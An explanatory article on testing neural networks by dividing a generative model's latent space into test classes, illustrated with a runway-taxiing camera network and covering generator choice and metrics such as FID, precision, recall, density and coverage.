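# Testing neural networks by dividing the latent space of a generative model into test classes

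## What it means to divide a latent space into test classes

Latent-space testing is a group of methods for testing neural networks that take in images or other sensor data. A tester trains a generative model to produce inputs of the same kind, such as pictures of a runway, each from a short list of numbers. The tester then divides the space of all such lists, called the latent space, into regions and treats each region as one class of test input. Byun and Rayadurgam (2020), in *Manifold for Machine Learning Assurance*, first proposed this as a way to judge whether a set of test images is varied enough.

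### Equivalence classes

The method adapts an old software testing technique. Testers can't run a program on every possible input, so they sort the inputs into equivalence classes, groups whose members the program should handle in the same way. ASTQB's *Test Analysis and Design*, a syllabus chapter for people training as software testers, explains that if one value from a class exposes a defect, the others should too. For example, a function might price train tickets by age, with one fare below 12, another from 12 to 64 and a third from 65. Three tests, one per fare, and perhaps a few more at the boundaries, give the tester decent grounds to stop.

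The grounds for testing only one member of a class come from the specification, which sets where the treatment changes. They also depend on the class being uniform, meaning that the program gets either all of its members right or all of them wrong. If a programmer types 56 where the specification has 65, the class from 12 to 64 is no longer uniform, and a single test at age 30 misses the bug.

A network that reads pixels has no specification that divides its inputs into classes. There are roughly 10^1233 possible images of 16 by 32 pixels with 256 grey levels, nearly all of them noise, and no rule about pixel values picks out the ones that show an aircraft slightly left of the centreline under cloud. *Input Distribution Coverage* (Dola, Dwyer and Soffa, 2023) gives this as the reason the usual ways of partitioning inputs do not carry over to neural networks. Testers can also group an ordinary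 program's inputs by which branches of the code they run, but this doesn't work for a neural network because every neuron computes something for every image.

Some researchers write down the relevant features by hand (position, weather, tyre marks). *Generating Diverse and Rare Inputs for Neural Networks* (Dola, McDaniel and colleagues, 2024) objects that such lists take experts a lot of work and are hard to produce for complex images. Checking the network's answers is also laborious. *Input Prioritization for Testing Neural Networks* (Byun, Sharma and colleagues, 2019) notes that if a program could work out the right answer by itself, the network would not be needed.

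### The generator and its latent space

A generative model learns from examples to produce new examples of the same kind, and here it replaces the missing specification. All the testing work above that uses a generative model uses a variational autoencoder (VAE), which consists of two networks, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder maps an image x to a probability distribution over positions z in a space with few dimensions, called the latent space. This distribution has a mean and a spread on each axis of the space. The decoder maps a position in the latent space to an image.

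Before training, the designer picks a probability distribution over the latent space, called the prior. The usual choice is a standard normal distribution in k dimensions, in which each coordinate independently follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Training then adjusts both networks to maximise the following quantity, averaged over the training images:

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}[\log p(x|z)] - \mathrm{KL}(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z))$$

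Here q(z|x) is the encoder's cloud for image x, p(x|z) is the probability the decoder assigns to that image given z, and p(z) is the prior. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one distribution differs from another. The left-hand term rewards the encoder and decoder for reproducing the image, and the right-hand term penalises clouds that stray from the prior. Because of that penalty, a tester can draw z from the prior after training, decode it without using the encoder, and expect a plausible new picture. A decoder used this way is called a generator, written G.

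Suppose a sheet is covered with handwritten zeros that lean further over towards the right and have thicker strokes towards the top. Slant and thickness are the two latent axes. The 2024 paper by Dola and colleagues has a figure of this sort, with each axis running from −6 to 6 and divided into ten intervals. That gives 100 cells, one of which might hold thin, strongly slanted zeros. A tester who decodes one point from each cell gets 100 visibly different zeros for testing a digit classifier. Each cell corresponds to an age band in the ticket program.

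Byun and Rayadurgam illustrate the idea by dividing stroke thickness into three levels, but they warn that the designer can't control which human-readable feature an axis represents. Some axes represent none. Dola, Dwyer and Soffa trained a VAE with six latent axes on dSprites, a dataset of simple shapes on a 64 by 64 grid. Five axes came to control horizontal position, vertical position, size, rotation and shape. Moving along the sixth didn't change the image. The encoder's distribution on that axis was almost identical to the prior for every image, with a divergence of 0.0014, compared with values three orders of magnitude larger on the other axes. They call the sixth axis a noise dimension and leave it out, because dividing it would produce classes that don't differ, and they keep the five informative axes.

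### The runway camera

A recurring application in this literature is an aircraft that steers itself along a runway using a camera. Boeing's experimental system for this task is TaxiNet. From each image taken by a forward-facing camera on the right wing, a neural network estimates the cross-track error and the heading error. The cross-track error is the aircraft's sideways offset from the centreline, and the heading error is the angle between its direction and the centreline. A handwritten controller converts the two estimates into a steering angle. According to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft always stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline.

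Researchers have built networks of very different sizes for this job. The one in *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) has around 100 layers and more than two million parameters, and takes colour images of 360 by 200 pixels as input. *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer, 2020) shrinks the images to 8 by 16 grey pixels and uses a network with only 32 rectified linear units, which are neurons that output zero for any negative input.

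The running example lies between the two and is the version that the 2024 paper tested with its tool, CIT4DNN. Each input is a runway image of 16 by 32 pixels, labeled with a heading angle and a cross-track position. The network under test, f, is a small convolutional network from *Efficient Neural Network Analysis with Sum-of-Infeasibilities* (2022), with 688 rectified linear units in six hidden layers. It maps the 512 pixel values to two numbers. The generator, G, is the decoder of a VAE with eight informative latent axes, and it maps a latent point to a runway image.

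The images come from X-Plane 11, a flight simulator. Julian and colleagues, whom the CIT4DNN paper cites for the data, simulated a Cessna 208B Grand Caravan taxiing at 5 metres per second along runway 04 of Grant County International Airport. Byun and colleagues collected a similar set with the same simulated runway and aircraft, varying the aircraft's position, its angle and the weather. They used a simulator to avoid the cost of operating a real aircraft. The CIT4DNN paper gives 80,000 training and 20,000 test images in its text but lists 13,502 test images in its table of generator scores, so the size of its dataset is slightly unclear. It also reports a mean squared error of 63.31 for f without units, so it is hard to tell how many degrees or metres the network is off by.

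### Four things that are easy to confuse

The real input distribution is the distribution of images the wing camera will produce in service, across the runways, weather and seasons the aircraft encounters. Nobody can specify this distribution, or sample from it fully before deployment.

Dola, Dwyer and Soffa follow the standard assumption that the training set, a finite collection of images, is drawn from the unknown distribution of inputs on which the network should work. That assumption fits the runway network poorly, because its images come from a simulator set to one runway and one aircraft. The training data therefore differ from real-world inputs even before a generative model is involved.

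The generated distribution is what G produces when z follows the prior. Any number of images can be drawn from it. It can include combinations that no training image shows, such as a large offset to the left with a sharp heading to the right, and it can lack things that the training set contains. Dola, Dwyer and Soffa acknowledge that a VAE only approximates its target, since it may reproduce inputs imperfectly and its encoded data may not match the prior exactly.

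The test suite is the list of images that the tester runs, and the tester chooses its proportions, which can be far from any natural frequency. The sheet of zeros has one image per cell, so every cell gets equal weight. But if the ten intervals on each axis are equally wide, a draw from a standard normal prior falls in each of the four central cells about once in seven draws, and in a given corner cell less than once in a trillion. If a classifier fails on two of those hundred zeros, the 2% failure rate describes the suite. It is almost no evidence of how often the classifier would fail on zeros drawn from the prior, let alone on zeros that people write.

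### What testers do with the regions

Testers use latent regions in three ways. One is to measure an existing test suite. Input Distribution Coverage does this by encoding each image, recording which region it falls in, and reporting the share of regions that the suite reaches. An encoder returns a position for any image, even one unlike the training data, so the method first filters out such images. *TEASMA (2023)*, a study of how to judge whether a test set is adequate, treats this filtering as the main difference between Input Distribution Coverage and coverage measures based on neuron activity, which count those images too.

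Another use is to generate a new test suite. CIT4DNN does this by choosing a region, taking a point in it and decoding that point, which requires only the decoder and the prior. Researchers speaking at FSE (2025), a software engineering conference, asked for generators that are realistic, diverse and controllable enough to target a chosen region. Some generators, such as the anchor-guided method in *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (2026), search the latent space for failures without dividing it.

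The most ambitious use of test classes is to estimate how often the network will fail. This requires the failure rate within each region and the probability that a real input falls there. The prior only gives the probability that a generated input falls there. *Hierarchical Distribution-Aware Testing of Deep Learning (2022)* encodes a dataset and fits a smooth density to the resulting points. It does this to focus a limited testing budget on regions that are both error-prone and common, but estimating an overall failure rate requires the same kind of probabilities to weight the failure rate of each region.

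### From passing in every region to working on the aircraft

If f passes a suite that reaches every region, an engineer needs several further assumptions to conclude that f will work on the aircraft, and any one of them can fail while the others hold.

1. *The suite really did reach every region.* Eight axes with 20 intervals each, the setting in most of the CIT4DNN experiments, make 20^8 cells, or 25.6 billion. Practical suites cover combinations of two or three axes at a time, so "every region" is a much weaker claim than "every cell".
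2. *One image can stand for its region.* In the ticket program the boundaries follow the fares. On a latent axis they follow the distribution of the data, and nothing forces f to behave uniformly between them.
3. *The verdict on each test is right.* Generated images arrive without a measured heading. CIT4DNN compares two networks and counts a failure when they disagree by enough, so an error that both share goes through as a pass.
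4. *The generated images are valid runway images.* The CIT4DNN team itself expects inputs too far out in the tails of the prior to stop resembling the training data.
5. *The generator leaves nothing important out.* If G cannot draw a wet runway, no region contains one, and full coverage is still possible.
6. *The training data resemble what the camera will deliver.*
7. *Good answers on single images keep the aircraft on the runway.*

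The evidence on the sixth assumption is mixed. Julian and colleagues point out that real taxiways have skid marks, reflective puddles and paint spots. Byun and Rayadurgam built a VAE-based monitor for a taxiing prototype, and they list a stretch of runway with skid marks among the unusual cases it can flag. But in the 2020 analysis of Boeing's system, the researchers initially included an artificial tyre mark on the simulated runway, then removed it after finding that its effect on the network was negligible. They tested only one kind of mark on one version of the network, so this is weak evidence about puddles.

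The last assumption matters because the network's outputs affect the next camera image. In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021), the steering angle is φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ, where p is the estimated cross-track position and θ the estimated heading error. A wrong estimate steers the aircraft wrongly, so the camera takes the next image from the wrong position.

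Julian and colleagues tested this loop with their 32-unit network. In 400 simulated runs under four cloud conditions, the aircraft was on average 0.287 metres from the centre after 20 seconds, and 1.015 metres at worst. They then used a verification tool to search for damaging sequences of image disturbances. When every pixel could change by up to 0.028 on a scale from 0 to 1, they found a sequence of 26 steps that took the aircraft from near the centre to more than 10 metres off it. At 0.027 they found none. Because a solver chose the disturbances to cause harm, the result doesn't show how often such a failure would happen on a real taxiway. But a test suite that scores images one at a time cannot detect this failure, because it depends on the sequence.

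## Choosing the generative model

The runway example uses a VAE, which is an old design. *Generative Data Augmentation Without External Data* (2026) compared VAEs with three newer kinds of generator and found that the VAEs produced blurrier images. It would still be a mistake to choose a model for sharpness alone. Measuring an existing test suite requires an encoder, and estimating a failure rate requires the probability of each region. Dividing the latent space also only helps if the space has few dimensions and the images in each region share a property that matters to the network under test.

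### Boxes, styles and codes

A VAE meets most of these requirements by design. It has an encoder, and its prior gives the probability of any box of latent values as a product of one normal probability per axis. The designer also chooses the number of axes. The density of an image is harder to compute, because training maximises only a lower bound on it.

A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator against a discriminator, a second network that learns to tell generated images from real ones. The generator's input vectors come from a fixed distribution, so boxes and their probabilities work as they do for a VAE. But a GAN has no encoder, so a tester can draw images from a box but has no direct way to find the box that an existing photograph belongs to. There may be no such box, because GAN training can end in mode collapse, where the generator learns only a limited subset of features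 (Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024, *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*). Dola, Dwyer and Soffa's check for noise dimensions also relies on the encoder, so a GAN user can't run it.

StyleGAN, a GAN design that several testing tools use, adds a network that turns the input vector z into an intermediate vector w, in a space called W. The generator uses w separately at each layer, so a tester can change w at the coarse layers and keep it the same at the fine ones. In *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026) blend the w of one class with the w of a rival class at chosen layers and search for the smallest blend that changes the classifier's prediction. *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (2026) uses the same architecture to control single image features.

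The drawback of W is that no formula gives the probability of a box in it, because w is the output of a network. A tester can only estimate the probability by drawing many z, mapping them to W and counting how many land in the box. StyleGAN's input space usually has about 512 dimensions, according to *Reflections on Disentanglement and the Latent Space* (2024), and if W has about as many, nearly every small box will contain no samples.

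Normalizing flows look ideal at first. *Image Generation Models* (2026), a technical history, describes them as learning an invertible transformation from a simple distribution, such as a Gaussian, to the distribution of images. Running the transformation g backwards is an exact encoder, and it also yields the exact density of an image x:

$$\log p(x) = \log p(z) + \log\left|\det \frac{\partial g^{-1}(x)}{\partial x}\right|, \qquad z = g^{-1}(x)$$

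The determinant corrects for how much g stretches or squeezes space around x. But g is invertible, so it can't reduce the number of dimensions. A runway image of 16 by 32 pixels becomes 512 latent numbers, and a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels becomes 150,528. Splitting each of the 512 axes in two gives about 10^154 cells. A flow is therefore more useful for judging how typical an image is than for dividing images into classes.

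A vector-quantized autoencoder (VQ-VAE) replaces the continuous latent space with a codebook, a learned list of K vectors. The encoder E turns the image into a vector, the model swaps that vector for the nearest codebook entry, and the decoder works only from the entry:

$$k(x) = \arg\min_{k} \lVert E(x) - e_k \rVert$$

*Generating Realistic, Diverse, and Fault-Revealing Inputs with Latent Space Interpolation* (Duan, Dwyer and Yang, 2025) describes training that penalises both the reconstruction error and the distance between encoder outputs and their codebook entries. If each image gets one code, the K codes already partition the latent space, and the tester has no interval widths to choose. The model has no built-in prior over the codes, so the tester has to count how often each one occurs in the data or train another model over them. *Generative AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) mentions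 PixelCNN as one such model, and also warns of codebook collapse, in which the model uses only some of its codes.

The codes of a VQ-VAE don't automatically make good test classes. *Lost and Found in Translation* (2026) trained a ten-code VQ-VAE on handwritten digits. All ten codes were used, but the rarest was assigned to 1.0% of the 10,000 test images and the most common to 31.9%. Each digit makes up roughly a tenth of that test set, so the most common code must cover at least three different digits, and one test image from it would represent the others poorly. This was a single training run, done to check a theorem about codebooks.

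Two papers on highway traffic address this problem. *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) treats each code as a category of traffic scenario and checks whether the scenarios in it are followed by the same behaviour (keeping the lane, or changing to the left or right). If they aren't, the category may contain very different scenarios. *Behavior-Centric Extraction of Scenarios from Highway Traffic Data and their Domain-Knowledge-Guided Clustering* (2026) adds training terms that discourage such mixed categories. Both papers use vehicle trajectories, which are much simpler than camera images.

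VQ-VAEs usually store an image as a grid of codes rather than a single code. A grid of 4 by 8 positions with 256 possible codes at each allows about 10^77 combinations, so the tester still has to choose which combinations to cover. ARGUS, a tool by Duan and colleagues, avoids this choice because it doesn't use the codes as test classes. It blends the encoder outputs of two images from different classes and then maps the result to the nearest codes.

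### Why diffusion noise is a poor space to divide

A diffusion model learns to remove Gaussian noise that was added to its training images in many small steps. It generates an image by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step. In a deterministic version called DDIM, the same starting noise always leads to the same image. *Hierarchical Diffusion Autoencoders and Disentangled Image Manipulation* (2023) explains that DDIM can also run backwards to recover the noise behind a given image. Because the starting noise has a known distribution and the backward run works as an encoder, a tester could in principle divide the noise space into boxes.

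A diffusion model's latent space is hard to divide because the noise is as large as the image it turns into. Many systems first shrink the image with an autoencoder, and *The Evolving Nature of Latent Spaces* (2025) gives 64 by 64 by 4 as an example of the compressed size. That is 16,384 numbers, which Maryam and colleagues also list for Stable Diffusion, a widely used text-to-image model. Splitting each axis in two gives about 10^4932 cells.

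Covering only pairs of axes doesn't make Stable Diffusion's latent space suitable for defining test classes. In the runway VAE, a box on two of the eight axes might fix the aircraft's position and heading. In Stable Diffusion, it would fix two of 16,384 noise values, and the images in the box would have nothing particular in common. The coverage score would still be high, because with 20 equally likely intervals per axis, 3,000 random noise vectors hit more than 99.9% of all two-axis interval combinations on average, whatever the images show.

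Boxes also assume that nearby vectors give similar images. *Diffusion Autoencoders* (2021) reports that moving gradually from one noise vector to another did not change the images smoothly in meaning. *Reflections on Disentanglement and the Latent Space* reports that colours people see as similar lie close together in StyleGAN's latent space, but not in those of diffusion models. The noise does influence the content, since *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (2023) notes that the same starting noise gives similar high-level features however many steps the model takes. But that influence comes from the whole vector, and single axes have no meaning a tester could use.

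*Diffusion Autoencoders* trains an extra encoder that compresses each image into a short semantic code and leaves the small random details to the noise. *Global Counterfactual Directions* (2024) describes directions in this code that change one attribute, such as hairstyle, consistently across images. The code still has 512 numbers, and generating new images requires a second model of how the codes are distributed. A tester could divide the code into test classes along a few chosen directions and sample the others at random.

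Another candidate is the set of activations at the narrowest layer of the denoising network, called h-space. *Discovering Interpretable Directions* reports that a given shift in h-space has the same effect on different images and that the effects of several shifts add up. However, each denoising step has its own activations, which makes it awkward to define regions as boxes. The simplest alternative is to use text prompts, so that each region is every image the model generates from one description.

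| Model and space | Encoder | Density of an image | Size of the space | Natural region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | Yes | Lower bound | Designer's choice, 8 useful axes for the runway | Box |
| GAN, input space | No | No | 100 to 512 | Box |
| StyleGAN, W | No | No | Typically hundreds of axes | Blend between two classes |
| Normalizing flow | Yes, exact | Exact | One axis per pixel value | Box, with too many axes |
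| VQ-VAE | Yes | Needs a further model | One code or a grid | Code |
| Diffusion, noise | Yes, by running backwards | Costly to compute | 16,384 in Stable Diffusion | Whole noise vector |
| Diffusion, semantic code | Yes | Needs a further model | 512 | Box on a few directions |
| Diffusion, prompt | No | No | Any number of prompts | All images from one prompt |

### Which generators find usable failures

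Maryam and colleagues applied the same search to a VAE, a GAN and Stable Diffusion 1.5. The five tasks were handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers (SVHN), the small photographs of CIFAR-10, and two classes of larger ImageNet photographs, teddy bears and pizza. They took 100 starting vectors from each generator and kept those whose image the classifier labelled correctly. A genetic algorithm then mutated and recombined vectors until the classifier changed its answer or 250 rounds had passed. They ran every search twice, once with a small initial mutation step and once with one ten times larger.

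Two assessors looked at each failing image and chose the class it showed, or answered that it showed none. The study used 364 assessors in all. A failure counted as valid if both assessors saw something from the task's domain, and as label-preserving if it also still showed the class that the search had started from. Without the label check, an image that changed from an 8 to a 3 during the search would count as an error when the classifier correctly answers 3.

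These results are for the larger step. The percentages are the share of all failures that are valid, and the counts are valid, label-preserving failures from 100 starting vectors.

| Task | VAE valid | GAN valid | Diffusion valid | VAE usable | GAN usable | Diffusion usable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 74% | 70% | 40% | 36 | 42 | 12 |
| SVHN | 39% | 36% | 23% | 8 | 15 | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 31% | 32% | 62% | 4 | 5 | 37 |
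| Teddy bear | 100% | 84% | 94% | 9 | 23 | 46 |
| Pizza | 80% | 87% | 100% | 15 | 44 | 63 |

The simple models did better on digits, and diffusion did much better on photographs. According to the paper's text, diffusion produced up to 32 times more label-preserving images than GANs on CIFAR-10, but the paper's table lists 37 for diffusion and 5 for GANs, a ratio of about seven. The result for house numbers is less certain. With the smaller step, diffusion produced 15 usable failures, compared with 7 for the VAE and 5 for the GAN.

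The VAE's low counts on ImageNet come mostly from poor image quality. The classifier recognised only 14 of the VAE's 100 teddy bears before the search began. The models also differed in more than architecture. Stable Diffusion was pretrained on other images and then fine-tuned, while the VAEs and GANs were trained on each dataset alone, and only the GANs and Stable Diffusion took the intended class as an input. No latent space was divided into regions, and the VAEs' 400 to 1,024 latent dimensions are far too many for a tester to cut into boxes, so the benchmark's results bear on image quality and ease of search.

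On CIFAR-10, Stable Diffusion took 1.9 seconds to generate an image and the VAE took 2.5 milliseconds. If images are generated one at a time, with 25 candidates per round and the average number of rounds at the larger step, finding one failure takes about 11 minutes with diffusion and just over a second with the VAE. But diffusion took less time to prepare on ImageNet, where fine-tuning Stable Diffusion on the two classes took half an hour and training the GAN took 15 days.

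### What later comparisons changed

Mzoughi, Haj Yahmed and colleagues (2025) confirm in *Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators* that VAEs handle complex photographs poorly. They ran SINVAD, a VAE-based tool, and three other test generators on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. On ImageNet SINVAD made the classifier fail every time, the highest rate of the four, but its outputs included plain black images. They suggest replacing the VAE with a VQ-VAE.

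*Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* does use one, and reports finding more failures than SINVAD, CIT4DNN and the StyleGAN-based tool Mimicry under equal budgets. It counts a changed prediction as a failure even when nobody has confirmed the label, so its totals aren't comparable with the usable failures in the table.

Later evidence for GANs is slightly more favourable. Merabishvili and colleagues had people check 25 images near the decision boundary for each StyleGAN2 setting. On CIFAR-10, the reviewers accepted 52% in the basic setting and up to 68% after truncation, which pulls latent vectors towards their average. The rate for the plain GAN in the 2024 benchmark was 32%. The size of the gain is uncertain because the procedures differ, in particular because StyleGAN2's images were first screened automatically.

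*HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (Weissl, Riccio and colleagues, 2026) revises the 2024 result the most. It compares Mimicry with two ways of steering a diffusion model. GIFTbench mutates the starting noise of a fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5, much as Maryam and colleagues did. HyNeA, the team's own tool, attaches a small side network to the diffusion model and adjusts that network's weights for each test until the classifier fails in the chosen way.

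Human raters judged that 79% of HyNeA's ImageNet images kept their label, against 46% for GIFTbench and 29% for Mimicry. But the two diffusion tools used different base models, and GIFTbench covered only teddy bears and pizza. The survey had 20 valid responses and only fair agreement between raters, so the exact percentages deserve little weight, though the gap between HyNeA and the others is large. GIFTbench also had trouble steering the classifier to a target class. In 75 to 84% of its ImageNet tests, the classifier's new answer was neither of the two classes it had originally rated most likely.

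A diffusion model's advantage depends heavily on how the tester steers it, and mutating the noise is a weak way to steer it. Better steering also reduces the number of classifier evaluations. HyNeA took 64 to 98 seconds per ImageNet test and needed about 25 evaluations or fewer, compared with about 2,500 for Mimicry. But HyNeA searches for one failure at a time and doesn't divide the latent space into regions, so it doesn't measure how much of the input space the test suite covers.

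### Choosing for the runway camera

For the runway network, the choice can go in this order.

1. *Decide whether there is a suite to measure.* The engineer has a set of simulated test images and wants to know what it lacks. That requires an encoder, so a GAN is out unless the engineer adds a way to invert it.
2. *Count what varies.* In the simulator it is mainly position, heading and weather, so a handful of latent axes should do and boxes are practical. If the images needed hundreds of axes, codes or a few directions in a semantic code would be the better bet.
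3. *Look at the images.* At 16 by 32 grey pixels there is little fine detail for a VAE to blur. A measured comparison with real data should still come before any testing.
4. *Ask where the right answers will come from.* A plain VAE's images come without a known heading or offset. A generator that takes both as inputs would supply an intended answer with every image, although someone must check that the picture matches it.
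5. *Work out the cost.* At the speeds Maryam and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10, generating 10,000 images once would take a VAE under half a minute and a diffusion model a little over five hours. The engineer could afford either, but a search that generates thousands of candidates per failure is another matter.

These answers point to a VAE, preferably one that takes heading and offset as inputs.

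The choice of model would be different for the larger taxiing network, whose colour images hold 216,000 values each. A VAE might smooth away the skid marks and puddles that the engineer most wants to test. Weissl and colleagues had no suitable generator for road scenes in Mimicry, so they used a Stable Diffusion model fine-tuned on driving images and guided it with maps of where the road and vehicles should be. An engineer could do the same with runways and define the regions by conditions, such as a wet surface with the aircraft left of the centreline. Those regions would have no probabilities, so the engineer would have to find out from weather and airport records how often the runway is wet.

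## Checking how well the generator matches real data

Before the engineer tests f with images from a VAE, someone has to check that those images match the data. The generator may draw runways unlike any in the data, which can cause false alarms, or it may fail to draw some runways that are in the data, which leaves some situations without a test class. These problems have different remedies, so the engineer needs to know which one the generator has. The "real" images used to score the generator are reference images, which for the runway come from a flight simulator.

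### Why one score can't separate the two problems

The most widely used score for image generators is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). The tester passes real and generated images through a pretrained image classifier and keeps a list of its internal activations for each image. This list is called an embedding. Comparing pixels directly would mislead, because shifting a picture by one pixel can change most of its values while a person sees no difference. The tester then treats each set of embeddings as a normal distribution and computes the distance between the two:

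$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

Here μ is the mean and Σ the covariance, with r for real and g for generated. Lower is better.

With only one feature, FID is the squared difference of the means plus the squared difference of the standard deviations. Suppose the real images have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Two generators with mean 0 and standard deviations of 0.5 and 1.5 both get an FID of 0.25, even though the first misses the extremes of the real data and the second covers them but also produces images more extreme than any real ones.

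Real generators can also have similar FIDs but different faults. *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models* (Kynkäänniemi et al., 2019) compared four versions of StyleGAN trained on faces. One produced good faces with somewhat limited variety and another produced varied faces that were nearly all poor, yet their FIDs were almost equal. The version with the best FID produced some visibly distorted faces.

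### Precision, recall, density and coverage

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues proposed two scores instead. Precision is the share of generated images that look real, and recall is the share of real images that the generator could have produced. Nobody knows the exact boundary of "looks real", so the method approximates it with balls around the images at hand:

1. Take equal numbers of real and generated images (they used 50,000 of each) and compute an embedding for every one.
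2. For each real embedding x, find the distance r(x) to its k-th nearest neighbour among the other real ones. They used k = 3.
3. Draw a ball of radius r(x) around each x. The balls together stand for the region of realistic images.
4. Precision is the share of generated embeddings that fall in at least one ball.
5. For recall, swap the roles. Draw the balls around the generated embeddings and count the real ones that fall inside.

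With N real embeddings x, M generated embeddings y, and B(x, r) for the ball of radius r around x, the formulas are:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}\big[\,y_j \in B(x_i, r(x_i)) \text{ for some } i\,\big]$$

$$\text{recall} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\,x_i \in B(y_j, r(y_j)) \text{ for some } j\,\big]$$

Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, replaced these with density and coverage, which both use balls around the real embeddings only:

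$$\text{density} = \frac{1}{kM}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\,y_j \in B(x_i, r(x_i))\,\big]$$

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\,y_j \in B(x_i, r(x_i)) \text{ for some } j\,\big]$$

Density is based on how many of the balls drawn around real images contain each generated image, and it can exceed 1. Coverage is the share of real images with at least one generated image nearby.

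A small example on a line shows how they behave. The real points are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10, the generated points are 0.5, 1.5, 2.5, 2.6 and 6, and k is 1.

| Real point | Distance to nearest real point | Ball | Generated points inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −1 to 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 to 2 | 0.5, 1.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 to 3 | 1.5, 2.5, 2.6 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 to 4 | 2.5, 2.6 |
| 10 | 7 | 3 to 17 | 6 |

Every generated point is in the ball around at least one real point, so precision is 1.0. The last column has nine entries, so density is 9/5 = 1.8. No row is empty, so coverage is 1.0. For recall, the balls around the generated points have radii 1, 1, 0.1, 0.1 and 3.4. They contain the real points 0, 1, 2 and 3 but not 10, so recall is 0.8.

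Without the real outlier at 10, its wide ball disappears, so the generated point at 6 is in no ball and precision falls to 0.8. The outlier had made an implausible generated image count as realistic. An outlier among the generated points can likewise inflate recall. The real point 3 counts as reproduced only because the ball around 6 is so wide. If the tester deletes the implausible 6 and keeps the 10, recall drops from 0.8 to 0.6, as if the generator had become less varied.

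Naeem and colleagues designed the coverage metric to avoid the second problem, since real data usually contain fewer outliers than generated data. When they added distorted images to StyleGAN's output, recall rose by more than 11% on one dataset and 15% on another, while coverage rose by less than 2%. They also simulated a digit generator that increasingly favoured zeros. Coverage fell steadily, but recall didn't reflect the loss of variety until more than 90% of the digits were zeros.

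Coverage also has a known value for a perfect generator. If real and generated images come from the same distribution in equal numbers, each of the k nearest neighbours of a real image is about equally likely to be real or generated. The image is uncovered only if all k are real, which has a probability of about 1/2^k. With k = 5, a perfect generator therefore has a coverage of about 0.969. Precision has no such formula. When Naeem and colleagues compared two samples from the same 64-dimensional normal distribution, precision was 0.68 and coverage was 0.97.

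### The scores of the CIT4DNN generators

Dola and colleagues scored the VAEs in their CIT4DNN study by coverage (with k = 5) and FID against each dataset's test images. The results are for the two-stage VAE they chose, which matches its prior more closely than a plain VAE does.

| Dataset | Test images | Latent axes | Coverage | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 10,000 | 9 | 0.751 | 43 |
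| Clothing (FashionMNIST) | 10,000 | 12 | 0.574 | 92 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 26,032 | 30 | 0.769 | 62 |
| Runway (TaxiNet) | 13,502 | 8 | 0.897 | 43 |
| Driving simulator (Udacity) | 2,451 | 23 | 0.274 | 120 |

The digit and runway generators have the same FID, but their coverage differs by 0.15.

The runway score means that about 12,100 of the 13,502 test images have a generated image nearby and about 1,390 do not. This looks close to the ceiling of 0.969, but coverage doesn't measure how many generated images are bad, and a single nearby image is enough to cover a real one. Suppose the tester generates as many images as there are real ones, and a share g of them are perfect while the rest resemble nothing real. The chance that a real image goes uncovered is then about (1/(1+g))^5. Setting g to 0.58 gives a coverage of 0.897, so a generator with 42% useless output could get the runway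 score. The runway VAE isn't necessarily that bad, and the team looked at random samples and found them similar to the data. But a tester needs precision or density as well to know how many generated runways are implausible.

By the same formula, the driving score of 0.274 is what a generator would get if about 7% of its images were perfect and the rest useless. About 1,780 of the 2,451 test images have no generated image near them. The small test set doesn't explain the low score, because a perfect generator would still score about 0.969 with a test set of that size. A failure that CIT4DNN finds in the driving network may still be worth investigating if the image is plausible. But passing the suite is very little evidence of how the network drives, because the generator produces nothing close to most of the test images. Dola and colleagues conclude that CIT4DNN's tests are as realistic as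 any that the underlying VAE can generate, but that is a low standard for the driving data.

The scores are more useful for comparing generators on the same data. On the runway images, a plain VAE got a coverage of 0.003 and an FID of 379. A VAE with a better balance between its two training terms got 0.807 and 68, and the two-stage version got 0.897 and 43. Both scores rank the three VAEs in the same order and the gaps are large, so the choice of the two-stage VAE for the runway is well supported.

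### What distorts the scores

All of these scores depend on the network that computes the embedding. Dola and colleagues used VGG-16, a classifier trained on ImageNet photographs, and had to repeat the short side of the runway images and copy their grey channel three times to fit its input. Naeem and colleagues warn against using such classifiers on images unlike those in ImageNet. In their test, GAN-generated digits that looked good got a density of 0.047 with ImageNet features and 0.491 with features from an untrained, randomly initialised network.

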